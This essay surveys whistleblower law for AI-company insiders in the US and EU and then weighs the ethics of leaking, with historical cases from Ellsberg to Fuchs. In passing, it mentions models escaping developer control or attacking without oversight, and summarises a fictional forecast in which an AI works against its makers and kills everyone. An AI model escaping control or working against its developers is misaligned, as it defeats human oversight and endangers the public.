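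Employees may also have to prove that they qualify for protection. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager took company documents and gave them to his lawyer, saying he wanted to report unlawful practices. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or what he meant to do with them. The judge also ordered him to hand them over. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a similar claim against a woman who had given documents to her lawyer as part of a discrimination suit she had already filed. An insider is therefore safer giving a lawyer documents that support a specific complaint than taking documents because of a general suspicion.

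### Reports to the financial regulator

Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule against impeding reports, protects direct communication with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA counts as impeding. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Sayidali and colleagues. It also pursues private companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up rewards for reporting violations.

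If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who made it can get a reward of 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

But the rule concerns deceiving investors, not endangering the public. A laboratory may well be committing fraud if it tells investors that a model passed safety tests it failed, but probably isn't if it admits the failure and releases the model anyway. Whom an employee tells first also matters. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law against retaliation in this area, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who complains to a manager and is fired before reporting to the SEC can't use it.

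### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of dangers that are not illegal. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, and may not adopt a policy or contract that prevents one. The ban on such policies and contracts can help employees who are still deciding whether to speak.

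SB 53 covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. A data-centre engineer who hears about failed tests at lunch probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a model that seems likely to kill 20 people doesn't meet the definition. The model must also contribute in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

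Employees can also report violations of SB 53, regardless of how many people are at risk. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, and no developer covered by the law may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So a tester who learns that the company has ignored its plan can report that without estimating how many people might die.

The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to a newspaper. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

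Other employees in California must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. It also lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. New York's general law also protects private-sector employees who tell public authorities about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law forbids it.

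### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true, but their motives don't matter.

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. A company that knowingly releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is probably breaking that law, so an insider who reports the danger is also reporting a violation. In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened a channel for insiders to send such reports.

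Under the directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the violation and met the other conditions. The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action within three months, or six if the case justified the delay. A person may go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would probably do nothing about the violation.

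These rights may, however, be of little practical use to an employee in San Francisco. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, and a French or Irish court probably couldn't get an American worker's job back. The DTSA's immunity doesn't cover disclosures to European officials either. A colleague in the company's Paris office is much better placed to make the report.

### The bills in Congress

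Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages, and companies could not force them into arbitration.

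The bill would protect disclosures about violations of federal law and about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that it covers weak security that might let outsiders steal AI technology. The bill would therefore protect an engineer who tried to keep a model's weights secret by warning that a foreign state could easily copy them.

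In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to its wording about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. They point out that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response, such as a new committee, and argue that the employee had no protection. This seems a real weakness, because junior staff often don't know what their managers have done about a problem.

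Supporters have tried several ways to get the bill passed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered an amendment with nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent for the whistleblower bill, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

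Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so someone could easily reintroduce it.

The other main proposal is the whistleblower section of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It protects disclosures to much the same recipients as Grassley's bill and offers much the same remedies. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary had not decided after 180 days.

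However, the draft defines an "AI violation" much more narrowly, as a violation of federal law related to AI. It also mentions disclosures protected under the law for federal employees, which include those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A judge might read this as extending the same protection to private engineers, but their employer could reply that that law has only applied to government staff. It would be simpler for Congress to add such dangers to the definition.

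The June draft would also ban states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would cover California's frontier safety law, SB 53. If it also overrode that law's whistleblower rules, a tester in California could lose a clear right to report a catastrophic but legal danger and gain only an uncertain one.

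The draft was later split into separate bills, and the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill.

### Who would remain exposed

Critics mainly complain that these bills help employees only after they have spoken. Under Grassley's bill, a company couldn't enforce an NDA against an employee who had made a protected report. But it could still ask new staff to sign one that appeared to forbid such reports, and many would believe it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to ban such agreements, as the SEC's rule does.

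Employees on work visas have more to lose. Someone on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for skilled workers, normally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Back pay that arrives two years later does little for someone who has already had to move their family abroad. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and letting workers with credible evidence of it stay and work while their complaint is pending, for up to two years at a time. Some people might file weak complaints just to stay in the country, so the government would have to check the evidence early.

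Outside testers may have no protection. Laboratories often let independent organisations examine a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. A tester might see that the laboratory had reported only the favourable results, but the bills cover only people the employer pays. The same problem arose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also protected contractors' employees.

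Even a protected employee has to show that her employer punished her for the report. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not for her objections, and she denies the accusation. An outsider can't tell from the timing alone who is right.

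A former xAI engineer has sued over safety complaints about Grok, the company's chatbot. The claims have not been proven in court. In a case like this, the plaintiff has to show that the law protects the complaint and that the complaint contributed to the company's response. California law presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected complaints, though the employer can rebut this. Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in federal law.

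### A test report that contains a secret

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco has test results showing that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her employer plans to release the model anyway. The results also reveal a secret training method, because they compare the model's abilities before and after each step. Her options would differ from law to law.

| Law | Whom she may tell | What she must suspect or believe | Can she include the training method? |
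|---|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity | A US official or her lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | The company has broken a law | Yes, if she does so solely to report the violation |
| SEC rule | SEC staff | The company has misled investors | Probably only as far as it helps to show this |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | The law sets no clear limit, but a trade secret claim is possible if she suspects no violation |
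| EU directive, if it applies to her | Her employer, a national authority or the AI Office; sometimes the public | A violation of the AI Act | As far as necessary to reveal the violation |
| S. 1792, if it passes | Certain managers and colleagues, US authorities, members of Congress | A violation of federal law, or a serious danger the company has mishandled | Uncertain |
| June 2026 draft, if enacted | Certain managers and colleagues, US authorities, members of Congress | A violation of federal law; perhaps also a serious danger | Only if her disclosure is otherwise lawful |

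An insider's lawyer is usually the safest person to tell first. The lawyer can work out whether the planned release breaks a law, which determines whether the DTSA immunity applies. If the release would contradict the company's published safety plan, the insider has good reason to suspect a violation of SB 53 and can confidentially give the research results to the attorney general.

If she suspects no violation, SB 53 still bars the company from punishing her for reporting a catastrophic danger. But the DTSA immunity no longer covers disclosing the training method, and a state law can't take away the company's federal claim. A judge might decide that suing her was retaliation. She can avoid most of this risk by reporting the danger without disclosing the method.

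None of the American laws sets a limit on how many documents an insider may take, but judges have objected to people who take far more than they need. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics, copied about 11 gigabytes of files because she suspected fraud against the government. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, partly because she had copied so many files indiscriminately. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge in California was more sympathetic to an internal auditor who had kept files from his bank and passed information to regulators. The auditor could argue that public policy excused him, but he would have to justify what he had taken.

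The researcher should therefore start with a short summary of what the model can do, how the company tested it and what managers knew. She can hand over the pages that prove these points and black out the training steps where the results make sense without them. If officials need the method to check her claims, they can ask her for it or demand it from the company. Getting it from the company also spares her from copying more files. She should be equally careful with the prompts that got the model to help, because they may be dangerous even if they are not trade secrets.

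None of the American laws protects her if she gives the report to a journalist. The journalist may have a constitutional right to publish some of it, but that right doesn't release her from her promise of confidentiality.

### Warning the public without giving secrets away

An insider can often tell the public that a danger exists without revealing how anything works. For example, the *Right to Warn* letter, which Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 others signed in 2024, six of them anonymously, warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

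The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them to let staff criticise the company in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Its most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that these employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but a company that agreed would still be relying on each employee's judgement about what was necessary.

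Another public appeal, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. People can usually argue about how fast AI should advance without breaching an NDA, because they can rely on published results and general reasoning. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, a prediction that doesn't tell a competitor how to train a model. Speaking lawfully can still be expensive. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested.

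However, warnings without evidence are easy to dismiss, because the public can't tell whether a departing researcher has seen something alarming or is just pessimistic about the future. Even saying "our latest model failed its safety tests" may breach an NDA, because the results are confidential. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which published Gitau and colleagues' analysis, lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This could help someone decide whether a worry is serious enough to report, but it doesn't give the public any proof.

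### Secrets released in the name of safety

AI companies worry that broad whistleblower protection would let secrets out. An engineer who wanted to help a competitor could attach a training method to a vague safety complaint and claim to be a whistleblower. A sincere engineer could include the method by mistake, or because they believe more evidence is always better. The more kinds of danger the law covers, the easier it is to claim that a disclosure concerns one of them.

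The usual reply is that confidential channels limit the damage. None of these laws protects an engineer who sends a secret to a competitor, even if the engineer includes a complaint. Officials who receive a secret must also protect it. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, and agencies can withhold trade secrets from people who request government records.

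This answer is good but imperfect for reports to a prosecutor or regulator. Hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016, and a small state office may be less secure than the laboratory. The answer is weaker for Congress, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its public record, and the courts could not punish him. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by sending technical details to a few staff with secure facilities and giving other members only a summary.

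The companies' concern is strongest about protection for public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if other channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Their proposal excludes classified information, but an AI company's own research is usually not classified, however dangerous. An engineer who reasonably believed that regulators would do nothing could therefore claim protection for publishing the training method along with the warning. Congress could prevent this by protecting the warning and the evidence needed to support it, but not instructions that would help others build or misuse the model.

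## Whether very high stakes justify breaking secrecy

An insider who has no lawful way to warn the public may have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking a promise or a law. If a careless AI project could kill millions of people, a few years in prison may seem minor compared with stopping it. Stakes that high are a good reason for insiders to give little weight to the personal consequences, but they don't show that disclosure would do more good than harm. They are also a much better reason to reveal evidence of danger than to release dangerous AI research.

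### The argument

The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The disclosure could change the fate of a very large number of people.
2. It would cost the insider a fine, a career or some years in prison.
3. What those people stand to gain outweighs what the insider stands to lose.
4. So the insider may disclose the secret, and perhaps must.

Saying that insiders may disclose means only that disclosing isn't wrong. The claim that they must disclose is stronger, because it means that staying silent is wrong, even for someone with children and a mortgage. Most people would hesitate to say that anyone must give up ten years of freedom to save one stranger, but they would probably hesitate less for a million.

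*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, applied this kind of thinking to AI soon after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. The writer feared that US defence and intelligence agencies would build unfriendly AI in secret and ignore warnings from their own staff, and so argued that AI researchers should pledge to fight unsafe projects through internal channels, with outside allies, "or even by revealing the risks to the public". The writer expected the pledge to work mainly through fear, because managers who couldn't trust their staff would add rules and vet people more slowly, and the project would fall behind.

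Several readers objected that agencies could avoid hiring anyone who had taken the pledge, which would leave the project with fewer people who cared about safety. They also argued that a leak might make the government speed up, because it would have lost part of its lead, and that distrust would slow careful projects as well as careless ones. On hiring, the writer replied that only a handful of people could make real progress, so if nearly all of them shared the norm, an agency couldn't make progress without them. That was more plausible when the field was tiny than it is now.

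Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, has made a more careful case against secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the first company to build artificial general intelligence will by default hide it for months while using it to speed up the company's research. During that time, only a small group under pressure to win a race could notice the system slipping out of control. The group's leaders could also gain enormous power before outsiders had a chance to object.

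Kokotajlo concludes that companies should be open about what their systems can do, which is different from telling employees to break the law. But a leak is important in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that he published with four co-authors in the same month. An insider gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that the company's latest AI may be working against its makers, and the public outcry leads the government to step in. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the people in charge slow down and another in which they press on and the AI eventually kills everyone. So even in this story, the leak only creates a chance to avoid disaster. The leaked memo also contains no instructions for building the system.

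The argument from high stakes is strongest in the situation Kokotajlo describes, where a few people know about a danger, most of them own shares in the company creating it, and everyone else bears the risk without having heard of it. If none of these insiders speaks, nobody will warn the public. It would be odd to put one person's career ahead of the public's chance to protect itself.

### Revealing a danger and releasing a method

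The first premise is that a disclosure could change the fate of many people, which leaves open whether the change is for better or worse. An engineer who shows that a company ignored a failed safety test gives regulators and the public a chance to intervene, whereas one who publishes a training method enables other people to use it. Both disclosures breach secrecy and have very high stakes, so people can easily use the justification for the warning to defend publishing the method.

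Someone who publishes a method on principle must also assume that the world is safer if many people have it, perhaps because outside researchers would find ways to make the technology safe. Specialists disagree about that, and the size of the stakes is not evidence for either side.

Warnings can also do harm by spurring rivals on, and a false alarm can ruin a harmless project and make people pay less attention to the next warning. But a government can investigate a warning and decide that it was wrong, while nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people have copied it.

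### What higher stakes change

A short calculation shows how much high stakes can justify. Suppose disclosure is either right and benefits other people, or wrong and does an equal amount of harm. The insider would lose $4 million, like the engineer facing punishment in the earlier example. Money here stands for everything people care about, including lives.

| Chance that disclosing is right | Benefit if right, harm if wrong | Expected effect on others | After the insider's loss |
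|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $10 million | +$2 million | −$2 million |
| 60% | $1 billion | +$200 million | +$196 million |
| 40% | $10 million | −$2 million | −$6 million |
| 40% | $1 billion | −$200 million | −$204 million |

If the insider is 60 per cent likely to be right, raising the stakes turns a disclosure that isn't worth the sacrifice into one that clearly is. If the insider is only 40 per cent likely to be right, the same increase makes a bad decision about 34 times worse. Once the stakes reach $1 billion, the insider's personal cost of $4 million hardly matters at either probability, but whether disclosure is justified still depends on how likely the insider is to be right.

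How sure the insider should be depends on the size of the possible harm compared with the possible benefit. If we ignore the personal cost, disclosure is worthwhile when

chance of being right > harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

If a mistaken release of a method would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the insider should be more than 80 per cent sure that releasing it is correct. If a mistaken warning would do only a tenth as much harm as a correct one would do good, a chance of just over 9 per cent that the warning is correct is enough. These ratios are made up, and a real insider could only guess at the true ones. The threshold depends on the ratio of harm to good, so for a given ratio it is the same whether a thousand lives are at stake or a billion.

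Higher stakes also make it more valuable to check whether disclosure is right before publishing. In the second row of the table, publishing at once has an expected benefit to others of $200 million. An insider who could first find out for certain would publish only in the 60 per cent of cases where disclosure was right, for an expected benefit of $600 million. Finding out adds $400 million, so it is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. No expert can offer certainty, but even an imperfect second opinion may be worth a great deal, and an insider who waits for one can usually still publish afterwards.

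Believing that the stakes are very high can make people less careful about estimating the consequences of breaking secrecy. Someone who has decided to go to prison for the sake of humanity may feel that they have already done the hard part, but their courage is not evidence that their estimate is correct.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each insider is quite reliable, the group may still be very likely to make a mistake. Suppose ten engineers know a method that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With 50 engineers, that chance rises above 99 per cent.

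Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of wrongly acting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Nobody in their model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone. They compare this to an auction in which bidders estimate what an object is worth and the winner, who made the highest estimate, tends to pay too much.

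In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants became a national pest. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared that Germany would build the bomb, confided in colleagues, and so helped to start Britain's atomic project. It is less clear whether that was a mistake.

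The 65 per cent figure assumes that the engineers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same reports and talk to the same people, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they all made the same judgement, the chance of a wrong publication would be 10 per cent, however many engineers there were. For a real laboratory, the chance is probably somewhere between these two figures.

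Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to lift the curse. The simplest is for people to share their information and reasons before anyone acts. This may be enough if one engineer has noticed a danger that another overlooked. But people who have heard the same arguments often still disagree, and sometimes the information is too dangerous to share.

Another remedy is for each person to allow for the curse when judging alone. An insider who favours publishing should ask how reliable that opinion is if every colleague with the same facts has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which people's estimates of the benefit contain random errors of a typical size. If publishing is in fact harmful by that same amount, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial, and among four people the chance that someone publishes is about 50 per cent. They calculate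 that each of the four should publish only if the apparent benefit exceeds one typical error, which cuts the chance of a mistaken publication to about 9 per cent. If publishing is instead beneficial by the same amount, there is still a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them will do it. In this model, at least, a good deal of extra caution only slightly reduces the chance of a beneficial publication.

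People can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. They might follow existing laws, take a vote, or act only if they think most of the people able to act would agree. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, because the most optimistic person would no longer have the final say. In 1974 a large group of American biologists agreed to pause certain genetic experiments until they could discuss the risks, and a conference the following year produced guidelines.

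These remedies do not suit an AI company well. If employees organise a vote on whether to leak, somebody may tell the management. Deferring to the law mostly means deferring to the company, since trade secret law lets the owner decide what to publish. A staff vote would also leave out researchers who refused to work there because they thought the project was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this last problem in general terms, and suggest that the vote, real or imagined, might include people affected by the decision.

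### When silence is the mistake

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, replies that people already face strong pressure to conform because they are loyal to their friends, fear punishment, and find it hard to work out that everyone else is wrong. The post lists lone dissenters who did great good, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. A general rule against acting alone would add to pressures that are often too strong already.

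This applies to AI companies, whose employees lose money, friends and perhaps their careers if they speak, and gain nothing comparable. If all ten engineers make the same mistake, believing that a dangerous product is safe or that somebody else will report it, no lone optimist will speak out and the public will hear nothing.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse can also work in reverse. If an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic person can block it. Suppose a warning will be credible only if all ten engineers sign it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that the warning fails is again about 65 per cent.

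"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also concedes that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. It argues that the curse could be real and still have been useful if it offset an even stronger tendency to obey, and that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. Whether insiders should defer to others therefore depends on which error is more likely in their group. When they have evidence of danger inside a company, fear and self-interest probably make silence the greater risk. The case for deferring is much stronger for dangerous methods, because one mistaken person is enough to cause permanent harm.

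According to the reply, weapons technology is an exception where caution is sensible, but altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there because people widely understand the harm. The physicists who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union are an obvious counterexample.

### The conditions philosophers set

Philosophers have tried to say when an insider may break secrecy, mostly in cases of corporate or government wrongdoing. In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes the philosopher Richard De George's rule of thumb for engineers worried about a product's safety. Engineers may go public if the product will do serious harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then tried every channel inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent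 the harm.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis argues that such a theory doesn't fit what real whistleblowers do. Many suffer badly for speaking, some reveal wrongs that have no clear victim, and few prevent anything. He bases the duty on complicity instead. In his account, employees must reveal a serious moral wrong if their work would otherwise contribute to it and they have good reason to believe that it would. A researcher who trained a model that the company is about to release recklessly would have this duty even if speaking probably wouldn't stop the release, but a colleague who worked on something unrelated might not.

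*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) deals with people who illegally disclose state secrets in broadly democratic countries. Delmas thinks this is normally wrong because it interferes with how citizens have collectively agreed to distribute power, but that it can be right if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate. The insider should usually try lawful routes first, and should take serious precautions to limit the harm. A private company's secrecy doesn't rest on a democratic decision in the same way, so the objection to exposing a company may be weaker. But an engineer who publishes a dangerous method also makes a decision for everyone without asking them.

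All three would require a serious danger or wrong. High stakes make this condition easy to meet in theory, perhaps too easy. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough, every employee of every leading laboratory could justify leaking almost anything. It is more reasonable to require something specific, such as a failed test that managers chose to ignore.

The evidence also has to be good. De George demands convincing documents only of people who have a duty to speak, so under his rule someone with a strong hunch may still go public. That is tolerable for a faulty product, where a false alarm mainly hurts the manufacturer, but it seems much too lenient for releasing a method that might help someone kill strangers. Experts who look at the same evidence disagree about how dangerous AI is, so an insider may never convince every impartial observer.

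Insiders should normally go to the public only as a last resort, after trying the lawful channels open to them. Delmas makes an exception when there is good reason to think those channels would be useless. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* says insiders should use internal procedures only as far as is reasonable given their own safety and the danger to others. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, complained about surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and committees of Congress. He later gave unclassified material to a newspaper, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, though they dropped those charges just before his trial. His colleagues could reasonably conclude that the approved channels were unsafe. An AI insider may also not have time to use such channels if the company plans to release a model next week.

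The insider should disclose no more than is necessary. Delmas contrasts Snowden, who gave his files to journalists and let them decide what to leave out, with Chelsea Manning, whose files WikiLeaks published largely unedited. Prosecutors said that the diplomatic cables Manning leaked identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. But editing cannot make a training method safe to publish, because the details make it useful.

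A promise of secrecy carries some weight, but how much depends on what the person promised to conceal. Delmas points out that a gangster who promises to keep quiet about a murder isn't bound to do so. An engineer's promise not to reveal training methods is very different, since it may protect the public as well as the company. Some philosophers would go further and say that people under such a duty shouldn't weigh the consequences at all. Delmas doubts that any professional duty is so absolute, but a promise is surely most useful when the person who made it has become convinced there is good reason to break it, so a slight expected benefit shouldn't be enough to override it.

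People disagree about whether a principled lawbreaker must accept punishment. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963 that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. Accepting the penalty shows respect for law in general and makes the person's sincerity easier to believe. But a sentence can be grossly out of proportion to the offence, and the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Delmas thinks it was defensible for Snowden to seek asylum because he had reason to expect arrest before he could warn anyone.

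Accepting punishment also can't make a harmful disclosure right. If a published method helps someone kill a thousand people, the engineer's ten years in prison do nothing for the victims, who never agreed to the exchange. Going to prison for a disclosure may be admirable, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose the risk on others.

### Daniel Ellsberg

Daniel Ellsberg had worked on Vietnam at the Pentagon and at RAND, and helped write the secret history known as the Pentagon Papers. He concluded that successive presidents had misled the public about a war they had little hope of winning. In 1969 he began photocopying the study's 7,000 pages with his friend Anthony Russo. He offered it to several members of Congress, who declined to make it public, and then gave most of it to the *New York Times*, which began printing extracts in June 1971. He held back the volumes on peace negotiations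 to avoid disrupting the talks.

Ellsberg surrendered within weeks and said he was prepared to answer for what he had done. He faced up to 115 years in prison. In 1973 the judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. He never returned to government work.

Ellsberg meets the philosophers' conditions better than almost anyone. He revealed deception about a war, had the government's own documents to prove it, tried Congress first and left out material that might do harm. Officials claimed that the leak endangered troops, but Delmas says no evidence supported this. The leak's benefits are harder to measure. American troops were already leaving Vietnam when he leaked the documents, and the war went on for years afterwards. However, the White House set up a secret unit to pursue Ellsberg and others, and members of that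 unit later organised the Watergate burglary, which led to President Nixon's resignation. Ellsberg said he should have spoken years earlier, before the war escalated.

Bostrom and colleagues treat Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case for their own principle. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among them and had to stay silent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting outsiders too, many of whom would have voted for release. This is sensible, since the insiders had a stake in the policy that the papers discredited. But it also makes the principle easier to bend, because a person who wants to leak can usually imagine a public that agrees.

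Ellsberg had also copied documents about American plans for nuclear war and meant to release them later. His brother hid them at a rubbish dump, and a storm in 1971 washed them away. Releasing them might have warned the public about plans that Ellsberg considered monstrous, but it might also have helped the Soviet Union. We can't infer from his record on Vietnam whether he would have judged that risk correctly.

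### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of classified files in 2013. The first story revealed that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. He said the public had a right to decide whether it wanted such surveillance. He left his job and his home in Hawaii for Hong Kong, and got stuck in Moscow after the United States cancelled his passport. Prosecutors charged him with three offences that together carry up to 30 years in prison. He has lived in Russia since 2013 and became a citizen in 2022.

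Some of the effects were clearly beneficial. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it. An official oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

The rest of the files are more controversial. In 2016 the House intelligence committee said that most of what Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and that he had done tremendous damage. His defenders reply that officials have never shown the public much evidence of this damage. Delmas noted in 2015 that fears of China and Russia seizing the documents remained unconfirmed. Because the evidence is secret, outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

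Snowden's disclosures about domestic surveillance resemble an AI insider's report of a failed safety test. His files on how the NSA spies abroad are more like dangerous AI research, because foreign targets could use them to avoid surveillance. Even if the first disclosures were justified, the second may not have been. His case also shows why a leaker's willingness to accept punishment is a poor test of whether a disclosure was justified. If he had stayed to stand trial, the phone records programme would have been just as illegal and the foreign files just as sensitive.

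### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and both told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked. Neither knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts. At least two other people at the laboratory also passed on secrets. Only a tiny fraction of the thousands who worked there did so, but they were enough to reveal the bomb's design.

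Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis for Britain. He began helping the Soviet Union in 1941, when it was fighting Germany almost alone on land, and believed that the Western powers were happy to let the two destroy each other. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was an ally at the time. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany.

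Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944. He said much later that he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if another depression brought extremists to power. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the main evidence came from Soviet messages, which prosecutors could not use in court without revealing that American codebreakers had read them. He was never charged and had a successful scientific career in Cambridge, England.

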